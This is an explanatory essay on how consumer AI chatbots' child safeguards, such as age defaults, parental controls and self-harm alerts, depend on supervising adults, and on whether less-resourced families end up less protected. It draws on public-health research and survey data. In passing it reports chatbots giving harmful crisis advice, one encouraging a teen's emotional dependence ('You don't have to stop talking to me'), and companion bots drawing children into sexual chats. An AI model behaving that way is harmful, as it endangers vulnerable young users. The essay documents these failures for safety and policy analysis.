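# Who is protected when AI safety depends on a supervising adult

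## What does it mean for AI safety to depend on supervision at home?

Many AI products for the general public have safeguards for children. Some work automatically, but others need a parent or another adult at home to set them up, watch for trouble and respond to it. Households differ a good deal in how much of this they can manage. The worry is that children in families short of money, time or technical know-how get less protection than other children who use the same product.

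OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has safeguards of both kinds. Suppose a 13-year-old girl and a 13-year-old boy both use it. The girl gave her real age when she signed up, and her mother has linked her own account to her daughter's. The girl's age puts her in the restricted version that OpenAI launched with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Because the accounts are linked, her mother can block ChatGPT at night and may get a message if OpenAI's reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. The boy entered his age as 19, so he gets the adult version, and no parent is linked to his account to receive a message.

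OpenAI has a backstop for the boy, but it may not catch him. Its age prediction software estimates a user's age from how the account is used. Under OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that looks like a minor's moves to the teen version whatever birth date its owner gave. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts with a stated age of 19. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts, during school hours and after, on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT repeated that age correctly in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A week on a handful of test accounts is thin evidence of how often the software misses real children, especially as it also considers how long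 an account has existed. The test does show that a child can tell ChatGPT his age and remain in the adult version.

A teenager who gives his true age but has no linked parent gets the content restrictions. Nobody gets an alert about him, though, and he sets any limits on his hours himself.

The girl has a true birth date on file and an adult who spent some time on the settings, and the boy has neither. Family income matters only if it affects how likely a family is to have those things.

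### The products and the risks

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI will discuss almost anything. Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The best known, Character.AI, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Fortune, 2025). A year later the company was in bankruptcy proceedings but still running while it looked for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Schools also use software with AI in it, and there the adult in charge may be an administrator. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes school accounts on which the pupil cannot change the content filter. AI toys put a chatbot inside something like a doll or a stuffed animal, often for children too young to type. Common Sense Media has warned against the ones that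 act as companions.

The gravest risk is harmful advice in a crisis. When Common Sense Media tested the four general chatbots named above in November 2025, it found systematic failures across conditions that included anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. A child may also come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. When a tester in the later ChatGPT assessment wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, ChatGPT's reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." Children can also be exposed to sexual content. The Character.AI chat records at issue in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) include explicit conversations that AI characters drew children into. Children may also learn less if a chatbot does their homework, as ChatGPT did in all 80 of Common Sense Media's attempts with its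 tutoring mode off. Their data can end up with strangers too. Character.AI planned to auction those same chat records on 1 December 2026, and 42 attorneys general went to court to object. The records came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them in minors' names.

Supervision at home helps with some of these risks far more than others. A parent in the next room might notice that the chatbot is writing the history essay, or that a child has stopped seeing friends, but cannot supervise a company's bankruptcy sale.

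### What an adult needs in order to supervise

Supervision capacity is the time, knowledge, language skills, money, authority and control over devices that an adult has available to oversee technology use at home. An adult can lack any one of these while having enough of the others.

Most obviously, supervision at home takes time. Teenagers use about 40 apps on average, according to a study cited in *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and each platform's parental tools cover only that platform. The committee also quotes the psychologist Jean Twenge, who studies young people and screens and called setting up the controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration."

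A parent first has to know that a control exists. To use ChatGPT's controls, they also have to know that they need their own account, and that a chatbot which talks to their son as a 13-year-old may still be treating his account as an adult's. Language matters at each step, because the parent has to read the menus, the help pages and the alert itself, sometimes in a hurry.

Parents with more money can pay for separate monitoring apps (the free version of Qustodio, one of the larger ones, covers only one device). They can also buy their child a phone. The committee cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of parents said their child under 12 uses a smartphone, most often the parent's own. A parent's phone is usually set up for an adult. A school laptop gives the child a separate device, but the parent may not be able to change its settings.

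Supervision also depends on the adult's authority, which is easier to overlook. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that a teenager must agree to link accounts and can unlink them at any time, although the parent is notified. The controls therefore depend on the authority the adult already has in the family. A teenager can also link to only one adult at a time, which is awkward when care is split between two homes or a grandmother is in charge until seven.

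Income is related to nearly all of this and is easy to ask about in a survey, but it is a rough proxy. The California committee points to work by Pengfei Zhao, Natalie Bazarova and Natercia Valle, who related the way parents guide technology use to economic, social and cultural capital. These are roughly money, people to call on, and education or know-how, and a family can have one without the others. A surgeon on night shifts may be well paid but never home when the chatbot is in use. An engineer who has just moved to a new country may earn plenty but struggle with an English help page. A family on a low income may have an uncle who repairs phones.

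If a study finds no income gradient, meaning no steady rise or fall in an outcome from poorer to richer households, the same data could still contain a gap by language or working hours. If it does find a gradient, lack of money may not be the cause. A lower-resourced household is therefore best understood as one short of income, education, adult time or technical support, and it matters which of these a study measured. The term describes a household's circumstances, not how concerned the parents are. A father with two jobs who has never opened the settings menu may worry about the chatbot as much as any other parent.

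### Sorting safeguards by who must act

A single product announcement can list a content filter, a night-time lock and an email to a parent as safety features. They differ in what somebody has to do before each one works, which matters a lot to a household with little capacity for supervision.

A built-in safeguard works without any action by the user or guardian, while a supervision-dependent safeguard works only if one of them does something, such as linking accounts or reading an alert. Parental controls, which let an adult limit, monitor or adjust a child's use of a device or service, are mostly supervision-dependent. A protective default is a safer setting that is on from the start and stays on unless someone changes it. The table divides AI safeguards into finer categories, starting with those that require the least action from the household.

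| Safeguard | Who must act | AI example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limit | Nobody at home | Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Fortune |
| Protective default | Nobody, unless an adult user wants to leave it | Automatic placement in ChatGPT for Teens; an adult placed there by mistake can leave by proving their age | OpenAI |
| Default a parent can unlock | Nobody, though a linked parent may switch it off | "Reduce sensitive content", a ChatGPT filter that teenagers cannot turn off themselves | OpenAI |
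| Opt-in parental control | A parent, who must find it and turn it on | Quiet Hours, when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT; no hours apply until a parent schedules them | OpenAI |
| Alert | A parent, who must link accounts, read the message and respond | Notices about serious self-harm concerns or possible disordered eating | OpenAI |
| Warning to the user | The child, who must read and heed it | Reminders to take a break, or to check a photo before uploading it | OpenAI |

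The protections at the top of the table are mostly the best ones for a busy family, but a limit or default meant for minors protects a child only if the company knows that the user is one. These protections therefore depend on age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age, from self-declaration to identity documents. Character.AI introduced a new age-assurance system along with its ban for this purpose. In *Building towards age prediction*, published in September 2025, OpenAI promised to default to the under-18 version whenever it was not confident of someone's age. The test accounts set up as 19-year-olds did not get that version, even though their users kept insisting they were 13. For a child like the boy in the opening case, even a default may depend on whether an adult was watching when he filled in the sign-up form.

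When a parent can unlock a default filter, a teenager with no linked parent keeps the filter, while one with an attentive parent may lose it. The parent may have good reasons to switch it off, for instance for a 17-year-old who is writing about a war. More supervision therefore does not always bring more restriction, and a count of which children have the filter on could show it on more often among less supervised children for this reason alone.

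Alerts depend on the most consecutive steps. The parent has to link the accounts and the teenager has to agree. OpenAI's systems then have to flag the conversation, and a trained reviewer assesses it if it involves self-harm or an eating disorder. After that, the parent has to see the alert, understand it and know what to do that evening. This process can fail at the company's end as well as the family's. Common Sense Media's testers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts, described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on every one, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can't go out until about three hours after accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

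A safeguard's row in the table can also change, because the company decides who has to act. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, stronger filters against sexual and romantic roleplay turned on once a parent linked accounts, according to a description at the time by CHILD USA, a child-protection think tank. OpenAI called parental controls "the most reliable way for families" to guide ChatGPT's use at home until age prediction was ready. CHILD USA objected to the opt-in structure and argued that companies could no longer "rely on users and parents to catch problems." By August 2026, OpenAI was applying similar filters to any account it judged to be a teenager's, whether or not a parent was involved. This moved it some way towards CHILD USA's position on content, but it has not done the same for alerts or Quiet Hours.

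### Three claims that are easy to run together

The California committee calls opt-in controls "a regressive system." It argues that parents with more time, digital literacy and resources are more likely to find the controls, set them up and maintain them than parents who work several jobs, have limited English or are less comfortable with technology. This is a plausible inference, but the committee gives no figures by income or language for uptake (the share of eligible families who turn a safeguard on). Readers may take the argument to mean three different things.

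One possibility is that lower-resourced households use AI in riskier ways. For example, their children might spend longer with a companion chatbot or turn to one for comfort because no adult is home. Testing this requires data on how children in different households use AI.

Another claim is that these households are less protected, which is what the committee is arguing. The evidence for this has to come from data on settings, such as who has linked an account, who has a filter on and whose child is on an adult account. In August 2026, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the total number of parents and teenagers with linked accounts among the things outsiders do not know, so nobody outside the company can break that number down by income.

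The last claim, that lower-resourced households suffer more harm, is the hardest to establish. The committee counted at least 11 lawsuits against OpenAI over psychological harm, including claims of wrongful death. These cases are reason enough to take the danger seriously, but they are poor evidence of which households are harmed, partly because bringing a lawsuit itself takes time, knowledge and support.

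Any of the three could be true without the others. Poorer and richer children might use chatbots in similar ways but have different safeguards switched on. A gap in safeguards might make little difference to harm if the safeguards do little. The committee quotes a 2023 review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone, who could not conclude from the evidence that parental control tools work as claimed. And if an alert seldom arrives, a family without it is missing less than it might seem. Families with the same safeguards can also fare differently. Two mothers might get the same alert about their daughters, but one can pay for a therapist that week while the other joins a waiting list.

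## How can the same safeguard protect some households and not others?

A company can offer a free parental control to every family that uses its chatbot, on the same terms, and still protect far more children in some groups of families than in others. The control does nothing until an adult completes several steps, and some families drop out at each one. If one group drops out slightly more often at every step, the differences compound.

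### Five steps to a working control

An adult first has to know that the child uses the product. That is easy if the chatbot has its own icon on the family tablet, and hard if the child talks to it on a cousin's phone or inside a messaging app. The adult also has to know that a control exists. A father who has never used a chatbot has little reason to visit the settings page where he would learn about it.

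Next, the adult has to set up the control, and the child has to accept it. On ChatGPT, a teenager can decline to link accounts, and on many services a determined child can open a second account. Finally, the adult has to notice what the control reports and act on it. This matters most for alerts, because a content filter keeps working even if nobody reads its reports.

Families also have to repeat some of these steps when a child gets a new phone, a parent forgets a password, or a teenager unlinks the account after an argument. If a family has a 95% chance of keeping a control active each month, it has only a 54% chance of keeping it active for a full year.

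### Two invented schools

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the steps combine. They don't measure how well any real control works.

Oakfield and Riverside are schools with 1,000 children each, and all the children use the same chatbot. With no safeguard, 100 children at each school would come to harm over a year. At Oakfield, 90% of families manage each of the five steps. At Riverside, 70% do. Assume for now that the steps are independent, meaning that a family which has managed one is no more likely than any other to manage the next. The share of families who manage all five is then:

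Oakfield: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Riverside: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

The control works for 59% of Oakfield families and 17% of Riverside families. A difference of 20 percentage points at each step grows to 42 points by the end.

Now suppose the control prevents 60% of the harm among the children it covers. The harm that remains at each school is:

starting risk × (1 − share of children covered × share of harm prevented)

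For Oakfield that is 100 × (1 − 0.59 × 0.6), or about 65 children. For Riverside it is 100 × (1 − 0.17 × 0.6), or about 90.

A protective default does not depend on the five steps. If it is as strong as the parental control and reaches 90% of children at both schools, missing the rest because they gave a false age, 46 children at each school are still harmed. But a company may well choose a milder setting for everyone than a worried parent would choose for one child. If the default prevents only 20% of harm among the children it reaches, 82 at each school are still harmed.

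| Safeguard (invented figures) | Harmed at Oakfield | Harmed at Riverside | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Parental control that prevents 60% of harm | 65 | 90 | 77 | 25 |
| Default that prevents 60% | 46 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Default that prevents 20% | 82 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Parental control and the 20% default together | 53 | 74 | 63 | 21 |

The strong default is best for both schools. The weak default is better than the parental control for Riverside, where eight fewer children come to harm, and worse for Oakfield, where 17 more do. Any default that reaches 90% of children and prevents between about 11% and 39% of harm will divide the schools in this way. A company can also combine the weak default with the parental control. The last row assumes that the weak default then removes its usual share of the harm that the parental control leaves, and both schools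 do better than with either safeguard alone.

The parental control also lowers average harm from 100 to 77, but it creates a gap of 25 between the schools where there was none. Nobody is worse off than before, and a company that published only the average could truthfully report a success. With schools of the same size, the control even has a lower average than the weak default, which treats them equally. If fewer than about 31% of the children went to Oakfield, the weak default would have the lower average. *Equity impacts of interventions to increase physical activity among older adults* (2020), a German modelling study, similarly concluded that the exercise measures with the greatest overall benefit might also widen health inequalities.

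### When the steps overlap and the risks differ

Multiplying the steps together assumes they are independent, which is a strong assumption. A mother who knows about a control is probably more likely than average to be able to set it up, because both depend on some familiarity with technology. At the extreme, the same 10% of families at Oakfield and the same 30% at Riverside would fail every step, and everyone else would manage all five. The control would then cover 90% of families at Oakfield and 70% at Riverside, leaving 46 and 58 children harmed. That is a gap of 12, about half the gap under independence. Real families are likely to fall somewhere in between, so multiplying the steps probably overstates the gap.

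Overlap also affects which improvements are worth making. Suppose a much better help page from the company raises the share of Riverside families who complete one step from 70% to 90%. If the steps are independent, the share with a working control rises from 17% to 22%. If the same families fail every step, that share doesn't rise, because the families who get past the improved step still fail the other four. Cutting three of the five steps would raise the share to 49% if the steps are independent, but it still wouldn't help families who fail every step. They need a safeguard with no steps, or someone to help them through the remaining ones.

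The number of children harmed also depends on which children the control reaches, so it can't be worked out from uptake alone. Suppose half of Riverside's children face a risk of 150 per 1,000 and the other half a risk of 50, so that the average is still 100. If the 17% with a working control all come from the safer half, 95 children are harmed instead of 90. If they all come from the riskier half, 85 are harmed.

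The schools may also differ in their starting risk. If Riverside's were 150, the parental control would leave 135 children harmed there and 65 at Oakfield, widening the gap between the schools from 50 to 70. The strong default would leave 69 and 46, narrowing the gap to 23, although a Riverside child would still be one and a half times as likely to come to harm, the same ratio as with no safeguard. If Riverside instead started at 70, the parental control would leave 63 children harmed there, so harm at the two schools would be nearly equal even though far fewer Riverside families had the control working.

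The default's equal reach is also an assumption, because defaults can have gaps too. If more Riverside children signed up with an adult's birth date, the strong default might reach 70% of them and 90% of Oakfield children. It would then leave 58 at Riverside and 46 at Oakfield.

This arithmetic doesn't show that Riverside is the poorer school. Only surveys of actual families can settle whether those with fewer resources drop out more often.

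### Active and passive protection

Public-health researchers faced this problem with seat belts and vitamins long before chatbots existed. In the early 1960s, the American physician William Haddon began to sort safety measures by how much they require of the public. In his 1980 retrospective, *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, he called measures "active" if they require much action from individuals and "passive" if they require none. Measures can also fall between these extremes. A polio vaccination requires a visit to a clinic, but it is much more passive than keeping children away from swimming pools every summer. Haddon argued that proven passive measures should have much higher priority because public-health agencies had consistently found them more effective.

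Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, gave the example of drinking water, which a city can purify itself or require people to boil at home. Their main case was the car. Manufacturers had added buzzers and warning lights to 1972 models to get people to wear seat belts, with no substantial effect, since most people found ways round them. Some 1974 models would not start until the people in front had dealt with their belts. Early results showed about half of drivers belted in those cars, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock, a big improvement that still left almost half unbelted. An airbag required no action from anyone, though Baker and Haddon were relying on early field tests and were somewhat more confident in airbags than the evidence justified. A chatbot's reminder to take a break is more like the buzzer than the airbag, because it works only if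 someone acts on it.

Haddon also thought the distinction made people ask who should do what. He accused car makers of stressing the driver's responsibility to avoid providing better crash protection themselves. CHILD USA objects to opt-in controls on ChatGPT for much the same reason. The comparison is limited, though, because a default for under-18s protects only users who have been identified as under 18, whereas clean water reaches everyone who turns on a tap.

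Haddon was concerned with the total number of injuries, while later researchers asked how the benefits were shared out. *Applying clinical epidemiological methods to health equity* (Tugwell, de Savigny and colleagues, 2006) multiplies a treatment's effect by the share of patients who get past each step towards receiving it, separately for richer and poorer people, and calls the result a "staircase effect". One of its examples is joint replacement for arthritis in Canada, which it credits with an effect of 86% on quality of life under ideal conditions. Among the richest patients, 83% had a doctor treating their arthritis, 50% of the doctors recognised the need for surgery and 36% of patients were willing to have it. For the poorest, the figures were 76%, 43% and 28%. Surgeons' compliance was 98% for both. The two groups differed by no more than eight percentage points at any step, but the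 final effect was 12.6% for the richest and 7.7% for the poorest, a ratio of 1.6.

Tugwell and colleagues filled some of the gaps in their data with guesses, and they also assumed that the steps were not highly correlated. Their other example, bed nets against malaria, illustrates how a group can be behind on most steps and ahead on one. They supposed that poorer families who had a net would use it more reliably than richer ones, at 85% against 60%, because mosquitoes troubled them more and they had fewer alternatives, such as screened windows. The poorest still gained less overall, because far fewer of them had nets. Similarly, a lower-resourced household with a grandmother at home all afternoon might notice that a child is using a chatbot sooner than a richer household would.

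Writers on health inequality had usually explained such gaps by the "inverse care law", which holds that medical care is scarcest where people need it most. White, Adams and Heywood (2009) argued that this explanation was too narrow, because it covers how much care people receive but not how well a measure then works for them. In *How and why do interventions that increase health overall widen inequalities within populations?*, they argued that inequality can enter at every stage of planning and delivery, and that one cause may be relying on people to change their behaviour voluntarily.

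*Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* (Adams, Mytton and colleagues, 2016) places measures on a scale, similar to Haddon's, of how much "agency" a person must use to benefit, meaning mental, psychological, material and time resources. Its example is folic acid, which women need around conception. If a health service prints a leaflet, a woman has to see it, read it, understand it, buy the supplements and take them. If a fifth of the remaining women drop out at each of those five steps, 33 in 100 end up taking the supplements. If millers add folic acid to all commercial flour, a woman only has to keep eating bread, and the same dropout rate leaves 80 in 100. Better-off people tend to have more of each resource, so small inequalities at each step may multiply into large ones. Adams and colleagues did not want to abolish leaflets, and thought that publicity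 about the flour might even lead more women to read one.

A measure that demands little of families usually demands more of somebody else, so *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* (2024) counts what both organisations and individuals must do. *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?*, an analysis of government strategies from 1992 to 2020, found 312 policies that could affect how much agency people needed. Only 19% were of the kind that required least from individuals, and 64% of those were voluntary for the industry. A safeguard that requires nothing of parents can still fail if the company is free not to provide it.

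### Which measures widened the gap?

The theory is persuasive, but the evidence for it is patchier than the folic acid example suggests. In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues (2013) searched across public health for systematic reviews that compared a measure's effects on people of higher and lower socioeconomic status, and found 12. Media campaigns fitted the theory best. A review of 18 studies found that anti-smoking campaigns widened the gap. Free folic acid supplements narrowed it, although only one study had tested them. Free fruit in schools either narrowed the gap or made no difference. Changes to working hours and to employees' control over their work narrowed health inequalities in five reviews.

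Other results fit less well. In a review of six studies, workplace smoking bans widened the gap, even though no worker has to sign up for a ban. Perhaps that is because smokers still have to cut down or quit, which is the hard part. In one review, higher tobacco prices narrowed the gap when people were compared by income or occupation, but widened it when they were compared by education.

The closest comparison to parental controls is programmes that taught parents to make their homes safer for children. Thirteen analyses found no difference between social groups and three found a narrower gap, which is better than the theory would predict for an educational measure. Some of these programmes also handed out safety equipment, which may explain the better result. Lorenc and colleagues found no data on inequality for restrictions on selling tobacco to minors, the closest comparison to an age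 limit on a chatbot.

They called their conclusion "tentative and provisional", which was reasonable because they searched only one database and one earlier bibliography, relied on the reviews' summaries of the original studies, and mostly had data on behaviour rather than health. They also noted that a measure that helps one group more does not necessarily create an inequality, since that group may have started out worse off. Riverside with a starting risk of 70 is the reverse case.

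Later reviews have added many studies, but the findings are still mixed. Thomson and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, covered 150 studies. Food subsidies and immunisation were among the policies that reduced inequalities, while others had no effect and some appeared to increase them. Hayre, Canning and colleagues (2026), in *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*, examined 35 newer reviews and found clearer support for Haddon's view, as measures that demand little of individuals narrowed gaps most consistently. But they had sorted measures into a pyramid beforehand, with the least demanding at the base as the most promising, so the fit between theory and findings deserves some caution. They also rated 16 of the 35 reviews as low or critically low in quality.

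Hayre and colleagues found that demanding measures can work too, if their designers tailor them to disadvantaged groups. Digital health programmes had better early results when they dealt with language and technical barriers. *What works to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in hospitalisations and readmissions?* (2025) likewise found that the measures that promoted equity were supportive and fitted to individual needs. These findings are the best argument for improving parental controls and not just replacing them.

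But support can fall short, as it did with smoke alarms in London. *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms* (DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) reports a randomised trial in 40 deprived electoral wards. In half of them, a programme gave away 20,050 alarms door to door, with fire-safety brochures in Bengali and other local languages. It also offered free installation and sent a postcard a year later about changing the battery. Over two years, fire injuries were no less common in those wards than in the others. A researcher visited a sample of council homes 12 to 18 months after the giveaway and found an installed, working alarm in 16% of those in the wards with free alarms and 17% of those in the other wards.

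The trial shows that a useful device failed because too few people completed the steps. It had no better-off comparison group, so it can't show that the giveaway widened a gap. DiGuiseppi and colleagues did not establish why so few did, but they suggested that tenants might have lacked tools, struggled with the instructions or worried about the landlord. They also suggested that cooking smoke in small flats might have set off so many false alarms that people took the batteries out. In *Smoke detectors and house fires*, an editorial on the trial, Pless (2002) reached the same conclusion as Haddon and suggested that officials might have to install and maintain the alarms themselves, or require sprinklers in all new housing for people on low incomes.

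## Which families have less capacity to supervise?

No standard measure of supervision capacity exists, so studies measure parts of it separately: parents' digital skills, what they know about their child's apps, whether they talk with their child about those apps, and which rules they set. Parents with less education tend to report fewer digital skills, and parents on lower incomes are less likely to report that their teenager uses a chatbot. The evidence that parents with fewer resources supervise less is much weaker, and on some measures they supervise more.

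### Four ways to supervise

Zhao, Bazarova and Valle (2023), in *Digital parenting divides*, measured several of these factors in one survey. They asked 530 parents of children aged 10 to 17, a sample that reflected the make-up of the US population, how they handled social media. Hendrix (2023), in *Study Investigates Differences in Parent Approaches to Children's Online Activities*, describes their measures. Economic capital included income, employment, internet access and the number of devices at home. Cultural capital included education and digital skills. Social capital included marital status, the number of children, and the level and style of parents' involvement.

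They also measured readiness for digital parenting, meaning how capable parents felt, what they thought of the technology and what they knew about it. Then they asked about four kinds of parental mediation, the general term for everything parents do to guide technology use:

- active mediation, where the parent talks with the child about social media and how to use it well
- restrictive mediation, where the parent sets rules, for instance on time
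- authoritarian surveillance, where the parent asks for the child's passwords and logs in to check
- nonintrusive inspection, where the parent looks only at what the child posts publicly

Parents with higher incomes and more devices were more aware of the risks of social media, and they did more active mediation and nonintrusive inspection. So did parents with an "authoritative" (warm but firm) style. Parents with lower incomes tended to see fewer risks and did less active mediation, relying instead on surveillance and on inspecting public posts.

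Inspection appears on both lists, perhaps because income affects it in two ways. A higher income could lead to more inspection by making parents more aware of risk, while something else about a low income, such as less time for a long talk, could also make a quick look at a profile attractive. Zhao and colleagues concluded that readiness was a mechanism linking parents' resources to their methods. If they are right, better information about risks could change how poorer parents supervise without any change in their income. But a single survey can't show which came first, and a mother may know about the risks because she talks to her daughter.

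Surprisingly, parents in the study who were more open to new technology worried less about the risks, and they talked and inspected less. Parents who spent more hours with their children also worried less and talked less. Parents with the time and familiarity with technology to supervise may not see the need to.

Checking public posts, one of the four methods, doesn't work for chatbots because a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT has no public page. A parent who used that method has to talk to the teenager, set rules or ask for the password instead.

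Almost 10% of the parents did very little of any of the four. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Oregon similarly placed 10% of 306 US parent–child pairs, with children aged 10 to 14, in a "low engagement" group. These families resemble the ones at Riverside who fail every step, though we can't tell from either figure how many of them are poor.

### When the child knows more than the parent

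Livingstone and Zhang analysed a survey of 2,032 parents in Britain with children aged up to 17. Parents with more education reported more digital skills, including changing privacy settings, which is similar to setting up parental controls. Their children's skills were not linked to the parents' education or the household's socio-economic status. A child in a less educated household is therefore probably more likely to know more about the device than the parent does. A parent who knows less than their child may need the child's help to set up parental controls.

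Parents with more education or higher status reported more mediation, such as discussing online activities or using an app to block websites, but they also reported that their children experienced more harm online. Livingstone and Zhang's explanation is that children who go online more run into more risks, so their parents have more to manage. Parents who supervise more closely may also notice more harm.

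The fieldwork dates from late 2017, when one in five children in low-status homes never or hardly ever used the internet, so the gap in use has probably shrunk, but some of it remains. The *Children's media literacy report 2025* from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 19% of 3- to 17-year-olds in ABC1 households (roughly, those with middle-class jobs) livestream their own videos, against 13% in C2DE, or working-class, households. Better-off parents may therefore have more online activity to supervise, as well as more capacity to supervise it. They may not have more AI use to supervise, because Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17, found similar rates of use at every income level.

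Even in the British data, status is only part of the explanation. In *Accounting for parental support for children’s learning online*, Zhang and Livingstone used the same survey and found that parents with better digital skills, a more positive view of technology or higher status did more to help their children learn online. The parents who helped most with learning also worried more about online risks, yet they tended to do less to manage them. Zhang and Livingstone suggest that managing risk may be a burden that puts some parents off.

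### Who knows that the child uses a chatbot?

Chatbot use is harder to notice when a child has their own phone. *How parents manage screen time for kids, AI chatbots* (McClain, Sidoti and colleagues) reports a 2025 survey of US parents with a child aged 12 or younger. In it, 31% of lower-income parents said their child had their own smartphone, compared with 20% of middle-income and 16% of upper-income parents. Nearly all the parents whose child had a phone gave ease of contact as a reason. A father who works until eight may buy his son a phone to keep track of him, but then he has another device to supervise.

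Among children who use AI, those in the highest-income households were the most likely to use it on a shared family device. Common Sense Media found that 31% did so in households with incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 20% in the middle group and 24% in households under $50,000. A shared tablet in the kitchen is easier to supervise than a phone in a bedroom, but a chatbot on a parent's account may treat the child as an adult.

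Many parents don't know that their teenager uses chatbots. In autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, for the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). They found that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents thought their teenager did, and 28% weren't sure. Even if every parent who said yes was right, about a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know it.

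The answers also varied with income. Among parents with household incomes under $30,000, 42% thought their teenager used chatbots, as did 42% of those with incomes of $30,000 to $75,000 and 54% of those with higher incomes. If teenagers at every income level use chatbots at the overall rate of 64%, at most 66% of teenage users in the poorest group have a parent who knows, compared with 84% in the richest. These figures are close to the 70% and 90% invented for Riverside and Oakfield, and they cover only the first of the five steps. If poorer teenagers use chatbots somewhat less, the gap is smaller.

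Parents' confidence isn't a reliable measure of how well they can supervise. In the UK government's *Media Literacy Parents Study Management Summary*, four in five British parents of 8- to 14-year-olds were confident that they knew which platforms their children used, and three in four were confident that they knew what content their children saw there. But much of what parents know depends on what their children choose to tell them. Of the children in the Common Sense Media survey who had used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of that group had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

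### Do poorer parents talk about AI less?

A conversation is the least demanding form of supervision, since it doesn't require a linked account or even a phone. Two recent US surveys had opposite results on which families have these conversations.

| | McClain and colleagues | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | One parent | The child |
| Child's age | 13–17 | 9–17 |
| When | September–October 2025 | March 2026 |
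| Subject of the talk | Using AI chatbots | Using AI safely |
| Yes, lowest income group | 43% (under $30,000) | 60% (under $50,000) |
| Yes, middle group | 50% ($30,000 to under $75,000) | 58% ($50,000 to under $100,000) |
| Yes, highest group | 56% ($75,000 or more) | 50% ($100,000 or more) |

In both surveys the difference between the lowest and highest groups is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either.

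The wording of the questions could explain part of the conflict. A mother who shows her son how to plan an essay with ChatGPT has talked with him about chatbots, but he may not remember it as a talk about safety. If richer parents have more of these conversations, their figures will be higher on Pew's question, which covers any talk about chatbots, than on the other, which covers only talks about safety. Among the richest families, the figures are 56% for any talk and 50% for a talk about safety, which fits this explanation.

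In the lowest income bracket, 60% of children said a parent or guardian had talked with them about AI safety, while 43% of parents told Pew they had talked with their child about chatbots. The safety question is narrower, so it should have received fewer yeses. Other differences between the surveys may explain why it received more. "AI" covers more than chatbots, including search summaries and image generators. The children could count a talk with any parent or guardian, whereas Pew asked one parent about their own conversations. The lowest bracket also reaches $50,000 in the children's survey and only $30,000 in Pew's, though even Pew's middle group reached just 50%. Nearly six months also passed between the surveys, and more parents may have raised the subject in that time.

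Age seems a weaker explanation. Children aged 9 to 12 were slightly less likely than teenagers to report a safety talk (53% against 57%), so including them should have lowered the figures a little. Including them could still have changed the pattern by income if poorer parents start these talks earlier, which is plausible because their children tend to get phones earlier. Pew has no data on chatbot talks with younger children that could test this.

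Race may also explain some of the difference. In the Common Sense Media survey, 69% of Black children reported a safety talk, compared with 51% to 56% of children in the other groups. Black families in the US have lower incomes on average, so their higher rate would raise the figure for poorer households.

Poorer parents may talk with their teenagers less about chatbots mainly because fewer of them know their teenagers use them. In Pew's poorest group, 42% of parents thought their teenager used chatbots and 43% had talked with their teenager about them. In the richest group, the figures were 54% and 56%. The middle group fits this explanation less neatly, at 42% and 50%.

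The claim that poorer parents talk less about AI rests on parents' answers, and children's answers contradict it. A survey that asked a parent and a child in the same home the same question would resolve most of the disagreement, but no one has run one yet.

### Who sets stricter rules?

Lower-income parents are stricter in some ways and more permissive in others. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, they relied more on using the child's password to check their accounts, which is a strict form of supervision. In McClain, Anderson and colleagues' survey, parents with incomes under $30,000 were also less willing than those with $75,000 or more to let a teenager use chatbots to find information (67% against 83%) or for fun (55% against 73%).

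The poorest parents were more accepting of chatbots for emotional support, however. Thirty percent would be OK with a teenager getting it from a chatbot, compared with 16% in the middle group and 18% in the richest. This is among the riskier uses, given how badly the main chatbots did in Common Sense Media's mental health tests. A chatbot may look better than nothing where a counsellor costs too much or has no appointments available, but Pew doesn't report why parents answered as they did.

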